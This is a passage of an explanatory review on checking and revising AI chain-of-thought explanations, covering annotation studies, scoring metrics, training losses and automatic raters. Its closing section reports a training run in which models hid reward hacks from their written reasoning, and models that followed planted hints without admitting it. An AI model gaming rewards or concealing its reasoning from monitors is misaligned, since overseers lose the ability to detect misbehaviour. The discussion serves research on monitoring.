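For the same reason, the annotator could leave the step about shrimp alone. Correcting it makes the explanation more informative but isn't necessary for the answer.

Choosing the right fact from a passage can be harder. Another question was whether the singer Kelly Clarkson had outsold the winner of season 4 of *American Idol*, Carrie Underwood. GPT-3 gave Clarkson 25 million albums and Underwood 15 million, and answered yes. The retrieved text gives Clarkson 28 million, but it has two figures for Underwood, 66 million worldwide and 16.3 million in the United States. An annotator who chose the figure closest to GPT-3's would update both numbers but keep the wrong answer.

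### When an early step changes

Correcting one step can make later ones wrong. GPT-3 concluded that a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, and its first step placed the sea in Antarctica. Kim and colleagues place it on Mars and point out that it isn't really a sea. If an annotator corrects only the first step, nothing supports the second step's claim that the sea is dangerous, and the conclusion makes no sense. Only the step explaining what a lifeboat is can stay as it is.

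*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows that correcting a fact without changing the later steps that depend on it can break an explanation's reasoning. RARR is an automatic system that writes questions about a text, searches the web for answers and edits the text where the answers contradict it. One explanation claimed that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged, so the conclusion no longer followed.

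After changing a step, annotators should reread every later step and check whether it still follows from the steps before it. This check is REVEAL's logic task applied to the revised text.

### Errors in 300 explanations

The table shows how Kim and colleagues' twenty annotators sorted the errors in 300 explanations that had led to wrong answers on StrategyQA.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
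|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 43% | The Hooke Sea is in Antarctica |
| Out of date | 22% | A bitcoin costs about $6,000 |
| Insufficient knowledge | 18% | Crabs live in the ocean |
| No final answer, or bad reasoning from correct facts | 17% | None given |

According to Kim and colleagues, annotators could use the retrieved documents to revise the first three types, which make up 83% of the sample. The documents did not help with the other 17%, or about 51 explanations. In some of these, GPT-3 kept repeating itself and never reached an answer. In others, every fact was correct but the reasoning was wrong. The paper doesn't give separate figures for these two groups, so the share with bad reasoning could be anywhere below 17%.

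The 83% is the share of explanations with errors that documents could help fix, not a success rate. Kim and colleagues didn't report how long the revisions took, whether the revised explanations were correct, or how often two annotators chose the same error type. The last omission matters because the error types overlap. For example, an annotator who didn't know that bitcoin once cost $6,000 might call that price a wrong fact instead of an outdated one.

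The percentages also apply only to explanations with wrong answers. With this prompt, GPT-3 answered about 70% of the questions correctly, and the study didn't examine those explanations. Some may have contained false facts that didn't affect the answer. These errors are easy to miss because a correct answer gives the annotator no reason to suspect them.

### Editing compared with writing

Kim and colleagues expect revising an explanation to be much easier than writing one. This is plausible when the only change is from "pea" to "soy". Researchers in other fields have tested the general idea under the name *post-editing*, which means correcting a machine's draft.

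The results are most favourable in translation. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared editing machine drafts with translating from a store of earlier translations alone. Translators working from German into French produced 934 words an hour with machine drafts and 585 without, a gain of 60%. The gain from German into Italian was only 9%. Quality ratings were similar with and without the drafts. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), five judges compared 47 pairs of translations. They preferred the edited version 79 times and the one written from scratch 58 times, with 98 ties.

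Summaries are more like explanations, because an editor has to check the draft against a longer text. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), 72 people summarized either news articles or Reddit posts. Some wrote from scratch, while others edited drafts written by a model or a person. Separate annotators then rated the 720 summaries.

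For the Reddit posts, the summaries written from scratch were significantly better than the edited ones. Editing the human drafts also took significantly longer than writing from scratch. These drafts were the posters' own summaries, many of which added details missing from the post. For the news articles, the three groups' summaries didn't differ significantly in quality. Lai and colleagues conclude that editing was more efficient for news, but editing a model's draft was not significantly faster than writing from scratch after correction for multiple comparisons.

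Half of the people summarizing British news said they lacked background knowledge, and Lai and colleagues think drafts helped them get started. Annotators who check explanations often lack background knowledge too, so a draft may also help them. But the explanations that need revising contain errors, and inaccurate drafts were the least useful.

Even a good draft may save little time if the editor has to check all of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content, but didn't report a significant time saving. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes Tai-Seale and colleagues' larger study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time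 replying.

*A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) offers a likely reason. Editing a summary accurately requires reading the whole source, which can use up the time that the draft saves. Doctors who write up their own consultations are an exception because they already know what happened. Similarly, CoTEVer's annotators have already read the evidence by the time they have rated a step, which is a good reason to have the same person rate and revise.

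Annotators could also tell a model what to change instead of editing the text themselves. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, compared both methods with writing from scratch in a study with nine eye doctors and 144 questions about cataract surgery. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

Revising an explanation is probably better than writing a new one when the original is mostly sound but has one wrong detail. This is much less clear when the argument itself needs rebuilding, and none of these studies involved step-by-step explanations with evidence for each step.

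### Errors that survive editing

People who edit a fluent draft often leave serious errors in it. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians didn't adequately address the errors. This shows that expert review is not enough to make a draft safe, though editing may be no less accurate than writing from scratch, since physicians would make some mistakes that way too.

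Highlighting likely errors can help editors correct them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators edit machine translations containing 13 planted errors, such as a deleted "no" in a sentence reporting no significant differences. Translators who saw highlights on suspicious words corrected 16–20% more of the planted errors than those who didn't. Only three translators per language worked with each type of highlight, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Most translators thought the highlights had not helped them find errors.

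Highlights also changed how much people edited. Translators working into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as those without, while those working into Dutch changed about a third less. Low step ratings would direct a later reviser's attention to the faulty steps, but they might similarly encourage unnecessary changes or make the reviser careless about steps with high ratings.

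Highlights and ratings don't help much when the draft leaves something out. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice. A second reader, like the second physician in MedPRMBench, might notice what the first one missed.

### Measuring support and preservation

A good revision has evidence behind it and doesn't change more than necessary. Gao and colleagues measure both. Their first measure, attribution, is the share of sentences in the revised text *y* that a set of evidence passages *A* fully supports:

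Attr(*y*, *A*) = (number of fully supported sentences in *y*) / (number of sentences in *y*)

An editor could get a perfect score by replacing the whole text with a passage from the evidence. The second measure, preservation, penalizes this by comparing *y* with the original text *x*:

Pres(*x*, *y*) = Intent(*x*, *y*) × max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

Intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision completely preserves the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Lev is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Changing "Soylent uses pea protein" to "Soylent uses soy protein" takes three substitutions in a 24-character text. If Intent is 1, preservation is 1 − 3/24, or 0.875.

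Gao and colleagues combine attribution and preservation into an F1 score, using the same formula as for precision and recall. If the evidence fully supported the Soylent revision, it would score about 0.93. The next table shows how three automatic systems did on explanations that PaLM, a Google model, wrote for StrategyQA questions.

| System | Support before | Support after | Preservation | F1 |
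|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| LaMDA | 15.8% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 84.6% | 45.9% |

EFEC, an earlier system for correcting factual errors, raised support the most, but it often cut a text down to one sentence. LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, tended to change the text's style and purpose. RARR kept most of the text but raised the share of supported sentences by only seven percentage points.

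People can do much better than RARR, at least on simpler texts. Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages of factual statements by hand until they judged every sentence fully supported. Preservation was 88%, giving an F1 of about 94%, compared with RARR's 57% on the same kind of text. The researchers judged their own edits, so ordinary annotators might not do as well.

When the text is an argument, measuring preservation can penalize a necessary change. The revised explanation about crustaceans reaches the opposite conclusion from the original, so an annotator might decide that its purpose has changed and give it zero for preservation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measures heavily penalize the large changes that a badly flawed text needs.

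The two measures also fail to check whether the steps follow from one another. RARR's edit to the Homer Simpson explanation improved attribution and preserved almost all of the text, but left a bad argument. When Gao and colleagues had PaLM answer the StrategyQA questions from the revised explanations, its accuracy fell with all three systems, by up to 2.6%. Anyone who evaluates revised explanations should therefore check the inferences and the final answer as well.

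### Repairs and damage

A revision can also turn a correct statement into a false one. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a model revises its own answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered 25,870 factual questions from memory, then revised each answer using five retrieved passages. An automatic judge graded the answers before and after revision.

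Across three search methods, revision corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of all answers and changed 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong. In one answer that became wrong, the model had correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model switched to her.

A gain in average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues compare a method that corrects 3% of answers and spoils none with one that corrects 13% but makes another 10% wrong. Both raise accuracy by three percentage points, but only the second needs a way to decide which answers to leave unchanged.

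Whether it pays to revise everything depends on how much is already correct. Let *c* be the share of correct answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *h* the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − *c*) × *r* − *c* × *h*

Llama's first answers were right 47.4% of the time so, based on the figures above, revision corrected 18–26% of the wrong answers and made 6–7% of the correct ones wrong. If those rates stayed the same, revising every answer would lower accuracy once more than about 73–80% were already correct. Many explanations have a higher share of correct steps than that, so it makes sense to rate the steps first and revise only the faulty ones.

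The exact threshold wouldn't carry over to human annotators, who might spoil fewer correct steps than a small model does. Revision also did less well when an independent annotator graded a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the 470 cases with clear labels, revision repaired 8.5% and spoiled 5.7%. The net gain of 2.8 points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 6.1, so it could have been due to chance. The automatic judge gave similar figures for the same cases, which suggests that revision spoiled more answers in this sample than usual.

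Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also compared editing an answer with writing a new one, and found that the better method depended on the model. Llama's revised answers were 1.9–4.5 points more accurate than new answers it wrote from the passages without seeing its first attempt. For OLMo 3 7B, another small model, the new answers were 0.9–2.2 points more accurate.

### Revising without documents

People can sometimes improve an answer just by looking at it again. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) compared how people and models revise answers. The people were crowd workers in India, about 10 to 15 for each of three tasks, with a target of five per item. They first answered on their own, then saw the same item with an earlier answer (their own, another person's or a model's) and decided whether to keep or change it.

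| Task | People's first answers | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a film review's rating from 1 to 10 (mean squared error, lower is better) | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Match an answer to a mathematics question with the reasoning behind it (accuracy) | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Answer questions about the timing of events (accuracy) | 38.2% | 40.0% |

People improved on all three tasks, while none of the five main models improved consistently. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but a smaller share of their changes helped. These models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the results for people are more relevant to annotation.

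Agreement rose too, with alpha going from 0.685 to 0.731 on the mathematics task. But the second figure includes people who had seen someone else's answer, which could make their answers more similar without making them more accurate.

Tao and colleagues attribute any change to the revision process because they gave revisers nothing new except the earlier answer. But that answer is new information to someone revising another person's work. People who revised their own answers may also have benefited from the extra time.

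The experiment didn't include retrieved evidence, so it can't show whether documents improve human revisions. It does suggest that if annotators improve an explanation after reading documents, part of the improvement may come from looking at the explanation again. A comparison group without documents would therefore need the same amount of time to revise.

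## What the ratings are used for

Researchers can combine step ratings into a score for each explanation, train models on them, or use them to test automatic raters. A rating that is good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another. For example, one mistaken rating hardly changes an average over hundreds of steps, but a model trained on it learns from an error.

### Combining the step scores

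Suppose an annotator rates three explanations with five steps each, and a step passes if it gets at least 4 out of 5.

| Explanation | Step ratings | Mean | Minimum | Does every step pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1 | No |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1.6 | 1 | No |

The mean puts A above B, even though A has a false step. If that step is the conclusion, A is useless. The minimum puts A level with C, even though correcting one step would repair A, while C needs rewriting. Requiring every step to pass is the same as applying a cut-off to the minimum, so it doesn't separate A from C either. But it also works with named labels such as REVEAL's, which have no numerical minimum.

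Length affects the scores too. Adding five trivially true steps, each rated 5, would raise A's mean to 4.6. Adding steps can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Rewarding a model for a high mean could therefore encourage it to pad its explanations, while rewarding it for a high minimum could encourage it to state as little as possible.

Long explanations are especially likely to fail the strict rule. If each step passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps pass with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 95%, 86% of three-step explanations pass, but only 1% of those with 90 factual steps do. Ninety is about the number of checkable claims that reasoning models made in the long explanations Chen and colleagues studied. Real errors often cluster because one mistake leads to another, so the true pass rate would be higher. Even so, it makes sense to compare strict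 pass rates only between explanations of similar length.

In the main part of REVEAL, 77.3% of the 1,002 explanations have a step that isn't fully supported and 18.5% have a logical error. About 200 have neither problem. Of the roughly 800 that fail, about 775 have a support problem, so only about 25 fail because of their logic alone.

REVEAL's 20% pass rate therefore measures almost entirely whether the retrieved evidence supports the steps, so it depends on the search system as well as on the models. If every unsupported step were true and a perfect search had found the evidence, 81.5% of the explanations would have passed. The real share of sound explanations is somewhere between these figures, and probably above 20%, since about half of the unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues rechecked were true.

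*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to medical calculations. A model had to read a patient's notes, choose a formula, extract the right values and do the arithmetic. An automatic rater checked each stage and the final answer. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% under the older scoring, which checked only the final number, and 43.6% when every stage had to be right.

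Hidden mistakes in the reasoning may not explain the whole drop, because the new scoring was also stricter about numerical answers. The old rule allowed a 5% error, while the new one requires an answer of 10.65 to be correct to within 0.005.

Separate scores for each stage also help researchers find where a system goes wrong and where an improvement comes from. Wang and colleagues tested a system that does its arithmetic by running computer code, with and without formula lookup, and recorded which stage failed first in each unsuccessful case. Without lookup, the system got 25.6% of cases right, and the formula failed first in 53.5% of all cases. With lookup, accuracy rose to 64.7%, and the formula failed first in only 7.3%.

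### Training on revised explanations

Kim and colleagues propose using CoTEVer's data to train a model to write the annotators' revised explanations. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*. For a revised explanation, the loss is

L(revised) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(rᵢⱼ | earlier tokens)

where rᵢⱼ is token *j* of step *i*, and P is the probability that the model gives this token after the question and all the earlier text. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Reducing the loss therefore makes the revised wording more likely. A second loss does the same for the tokens of the corrected answer, aₖ:

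L(answer) = −Σₖ log P(aₖ | earlier answer tokens, revised explanation)

The basic idea of training models on explanations is sound. Kim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chung and colleagues, which found that it improved models' reasoning. But revised explanations can go out of date as easily as the originals. If an annotator replaces GPT-3's bitcoin price of $6,000 with the $21,282 on the retrieved page, the model learns a number that may be wrong within days. The annotator could instead write "A bitcoin has cost more than a Volkswagen Jetta", which would answer the question and stay true.

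### Training against low-rated explanations

Kim and colleagues also suggest training the model not to write the original explanations that got low ratings. For this they use *unlikelihood training*, a method from 2019 with the loss

L(original) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 − P(oᵢⱼ | earlier tokens))

where oᵢⱼ is a token of the original explanation. This loss is large when the model considers a token likely, so reducing it makes the original wording less likely.

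The formula penalizes every token in the explanation, including the correct ones. For example, GPT-3 generated the false step "Soylent uses pea protein". If the model gives "uses" a probability of 0.9 and "pea" a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 2.30 for "uses" but only 0.51 for "pea", the mistake. If researchers also train the model on the revision, "Soylent uses soy protein", that training makes "uses" more likely while the penalty makes it less likely.

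Penalizing a whole step can also discourage the correct parts of it. GPT-3's explanation about the Hooke Sea is a good candidate for a low rating, but it includes a correct description of a lifeboat. Penalizing the whole explanation would make the model less likely to write that description too.

Researchers could get around this by applying the loss only to steps with low ratings, or only to the words that the annotator changed. Kim and colleagues leave open how to use the ratings to decide which explanations count as incorrect, and whether a model should unlearn the wrong explanation before or after learning the right one.

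### Turning stars and ticks into labels

CoTEVer's annotators tick the document they used, and Kim and colleagues propose converting these ticks into training data for fact-checking models. The data would use the same labels as FEVER, an existing collection of claims for fact-checking.

| Statement | Document | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An original step with one star | The one the annotator ticked | Refuted |
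| The annotator's revision of that step | The one the annotator ticked | Supported |
| An original step | The one ranked tenth | Not enough information |

The same data could train a search model. Each training example would pair the small question in a step with the ticked document as a good result and the tenth document as a bad one.

These conversions require no extra work from annotators, but each label depends on an assumption that can be wrong. A one-star step isn't always false. In the harbor seal example, the first step is true, and the ticked document supports it. An annotator may also give one star for a bad inference, which a document about the facts doesn't refute.

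Labeling a revised step "supported" assumes that everything in it comes from the ticked document. An annotator revising the seal explanation might add, from memory or another page, that the seals spend the winter in the Chesapeake Bay. The document about the two coasts would then support only part of the step, and nobody checks the revised step against it.

The tenth document is also a doubtful choice for the "not enough information" label. All ten documents come from the top of a Google search for the step's question, so even the last may contain the answer. For "Where do crabs live?", the tenth page could easily mention that some crabs live on land. Training on that example would teach a fact-checking model to ignore relevant evidence and a search model to rank a useful page low.

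Some evidence supports this choice. In REVEAL, later paragraphs supported steps much less often than the first did. But annotators read a second paragraph only if the first wasn't enough to judge the step, so later paragraphs were compared with harder steps. The comparison doesn't show how often a low-ranked paragraph contains evidence when a higher-ranked one does too.

It is safer to have annotators label each pair directly, as REVEAL did, but this is a slow way to collect contradictions, and REVEAL has only about 210. A reasonable compromise would be to convert CoTEVer's ratings to labels automatically and have people check a sample of each label. If many of the "refuted" pairs were mislabeled, researchers could discard the pairs with that label and keep the rest.

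Kim and colleagues suggest all these uses but don't report training a model in any of these ways. MedPRMBench describes a related approach, training an automatic rater on labelled steps.

### Automatic raters on REVEAL

Jacovi and colleagues gave each automatic rater the same passages that REVEAL's annotators had seen, so the test measured the rater's ability to judge evidence rather than to find it.

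The table gives the results as *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each label, on a scale of 0 to 100. The T5 model is a smaller model that Honovich and colleagues trained in a 2022 study to decide whether one text follows from another.

| Automatic rater | Is the step supported? | Is the inference correct? | Whole explanation, one decision | Whole explanation, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
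| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| T5 model | 88.4 | 47.3 | – | – |

Every rater scored higher on support than on logic. The gap was widest for the T5 model, which had the best support score and the worst logic score. Its logic score was barely above the 44 that a rater would get by calling every inference correct. The model had been trained on pairs of texts, which prepared it to compare a step with a passage but not to follow an argument.

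Contradictions were harder to detect than missing support. When the raters had to distinguish the two, the T5 model's score fell from 88.4 to 55.0, and PaLM 2 scored highest, at 70.7.

In the last two columns, the rater decided whether an explanation was correct as a whole. It either made one decision about the entire text or judged each step separately, and then the explanation failed if any step did. All four models scored higher when they judged step by step. With a single decision, three of them scored below 44, the score for rejecting every explanation.

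This is good evidence for judging steps separately, but the comparison is biased towards that method. In REVEAL, an explanation is correct only if every step passes, and the step-by-step procedure applies the same rule. A rater judging the whole explanation at once had to infer the standard from a few examples, and may have accepted explanations with one minor unsupported detail.

The paper's ranges for the separate labels also don't quite match its averages. It reports an F1 of at most about 47 for incorrect inferences among the prompted models, but PaLM 2 could not average 77.6 with a score that low. The ranking of the raters is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

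These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Current models would probably do much better, but the gap between support and logic may remain.

### Automatic raters with an answer key

In later work, researchers gave automatic raters a list of the steps that a good explanation should contain. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, introduced MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which experts had written out the necessary reasoning. The automatic rater, GPT-4o-mini, takes one expert step at a time and decides whether the model's explanation supports it. The score is

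(expert steps that the explanation supports) / (all expert steps)

For the twelve models tested, these scores correlated with human experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87. When the rater had no list and had to work out the necessary steps itself, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.27. Its scores were also far too high without the list, averaging between 0.82 and 0.91 for every model, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

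The experts scored the explanations by checking for the steps on the same list, which helps explain why the rater agreed with them much more when it had the list too. The result is still useful because once experts have written down what a good explanation needs, a cheap model can apply their list much as they would. Scoring took an average of 311 minutes with one automatic rater and 3,708 minutes with people, not including the time spent writing the lists.

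The ratings also depend on which model gives them. Seven mid-sized and large models gave one set of explanations average ratings between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama models gave the same set averages between 0.70 and 0.89. A researcher who switched to a small model to save money could mistake the higher ratings for a sign of better reasoning.

MedThink-Bench also differs from REVEAL in that it measures how many of the expected steps are present, not whether each of the model's own steps is correct. On a question about a stroke patient who developed pneumonia in hospital, the model's explanation scored two out of three even though it named the wrong bacterium. It also called a white blood cell count of 8,900 per cubic millimetre slightly elevated, although this is within the usual range for adults. An annotator checking that sentence against a medical reference would mark it wrong,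 but a false statement outside the expert list doesn't lower the MedThink-Bench score.

This may help explain why MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter model, had the highest reasoning score but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% correctly with a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues point out that partly correct reasoning can lead to wrong answers and flawed reasoning to right ones. o3 may also have written down fewer of its steps, and steps missing from the text add nothing to the score.

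Wang and colleagues compared their automatic rater with two medical experts on 46 of the calculation questions. The table shows how often their yes-or-no verdicts matched at each stage.

| Stage | Two experts | Automatic rater and experts | Experts and non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 84.8% | 90.2% | 72.3% |
| Extracting values | 84.8% | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| Calculation | 89.1% | 88.1% | 66.6% |
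| Final answer | 95.7% | 97.8% | 91.3% |

The automatic rater agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, except on extracting values. Wang and colleagues write that it did better than every pair of people on the other three stages, but on one of these, the calculation, the experts agreed with each other slightly more often. A single question changes the agreement rate by 2.2 percentage points, so these small differences don't mean much. The figures also don't correct for chance agreement.

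The higher figure for formulas doesn't show that the automatic rater was better than an expert. The experts gave the same verdict on 39 of the 46 questions, or 84.8%. On the other seven, any yes-or-no verdict matches exactly one expert. A rater that matched both experts on all 39 would therefore have an average agreement of (39 + 39 + 7)/92, or 92.4%, even if it guessed on the other seven.

The automatic rater was worse at identifying the type of mistake a model had made. It agreed with the experts less often than the non-experts did on all six types of error. For arithmetic errors, its agreement was 73.9%, compared with 95.7% for the non-experts. Its verdicts are therefore more useful for finding the stage that failed than for explaining why it failed. The automatic raters tested on the evidence-traceable benchmark and MedPRMBench in 2026 also did well overall but missed some of the errors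 that matter most to patients.

### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

Because automatic raters are fast and cheap, developers could use their scores in *reinforcement learning*, where a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that earn a high reward. If the reward depends on the written reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well while reaching its answers in some other way, which would make its explanations less faithful even as their ratings improved.

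Google came across a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

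| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem was growing, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought it was shrinking. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). At the end, though, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

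In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. But the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

According to a passage of the report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids both training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning and using their output as a training signal. It does this to keep the reasoning useful for detecting misbehaviour.

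Google's result is a reason for caution about CoTEVer's proposals, which also involve training on written reasoning. Unlike the penalty in Google's run, which discouraged honest admissions, ratings based on evidence discourage false statements. A model can avoid low ratings by getting its facts right, as intended. It could also do so by making fewer checkable statements, or by writing a well-supported explanation for an answer it reached in another way.

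After training on revised explanations, for example, GPT-3 might write accurate sentences about where harbor seals live but still answer "no" only because seals and Washington seldom appear together in its training text. Annotators would rate the new explanation higher, although it would be no more faithful than the old one.

Google's result doesn't show that this would happen, because Google used reinforcement learning, while CoTEVer's losses train a model to imitate or avoid fixed texts. The result also isn't a reason to stop rating explanations, since measuring a model's reasoning doesn't change the model. Training a separate automatic rater is safe for the same reason, as long as nobody uses its scores to reward the reasoning.

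Training on written reasoning can make a model more open about what influences its answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models to admit when a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, had influenced them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for following new kinds of hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, the models followed a hint to a wrong answer without admitting it in 6% of responses, compared with 88% for models that hadn't had the first stage of training.

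The models in that experiment learned to admit their shortcuts, mentioning the influence of the hints 94% of the time by the end, but they mostly kept taking them. This kind of training requires researchers to know what influenced the answer, and here they knew because they had planted the hints. Annotators who check steps against documents don't have that information, so their ratings can't supply it.

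Reasoning models offer a practical way to reduce the risk, because they write a long working text and then a separate answer for the reader. Developers could train on ratings of the explanation in the answer, where accuracy matters most to the reader, and use ratings of the working text only for measurement. This may not fully protect the working text, since Mowshowitz suggests indirect pressure may be one reason models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. Developers could test whether training has this effect by comparing how often the working text mentions planted hints before and after it.
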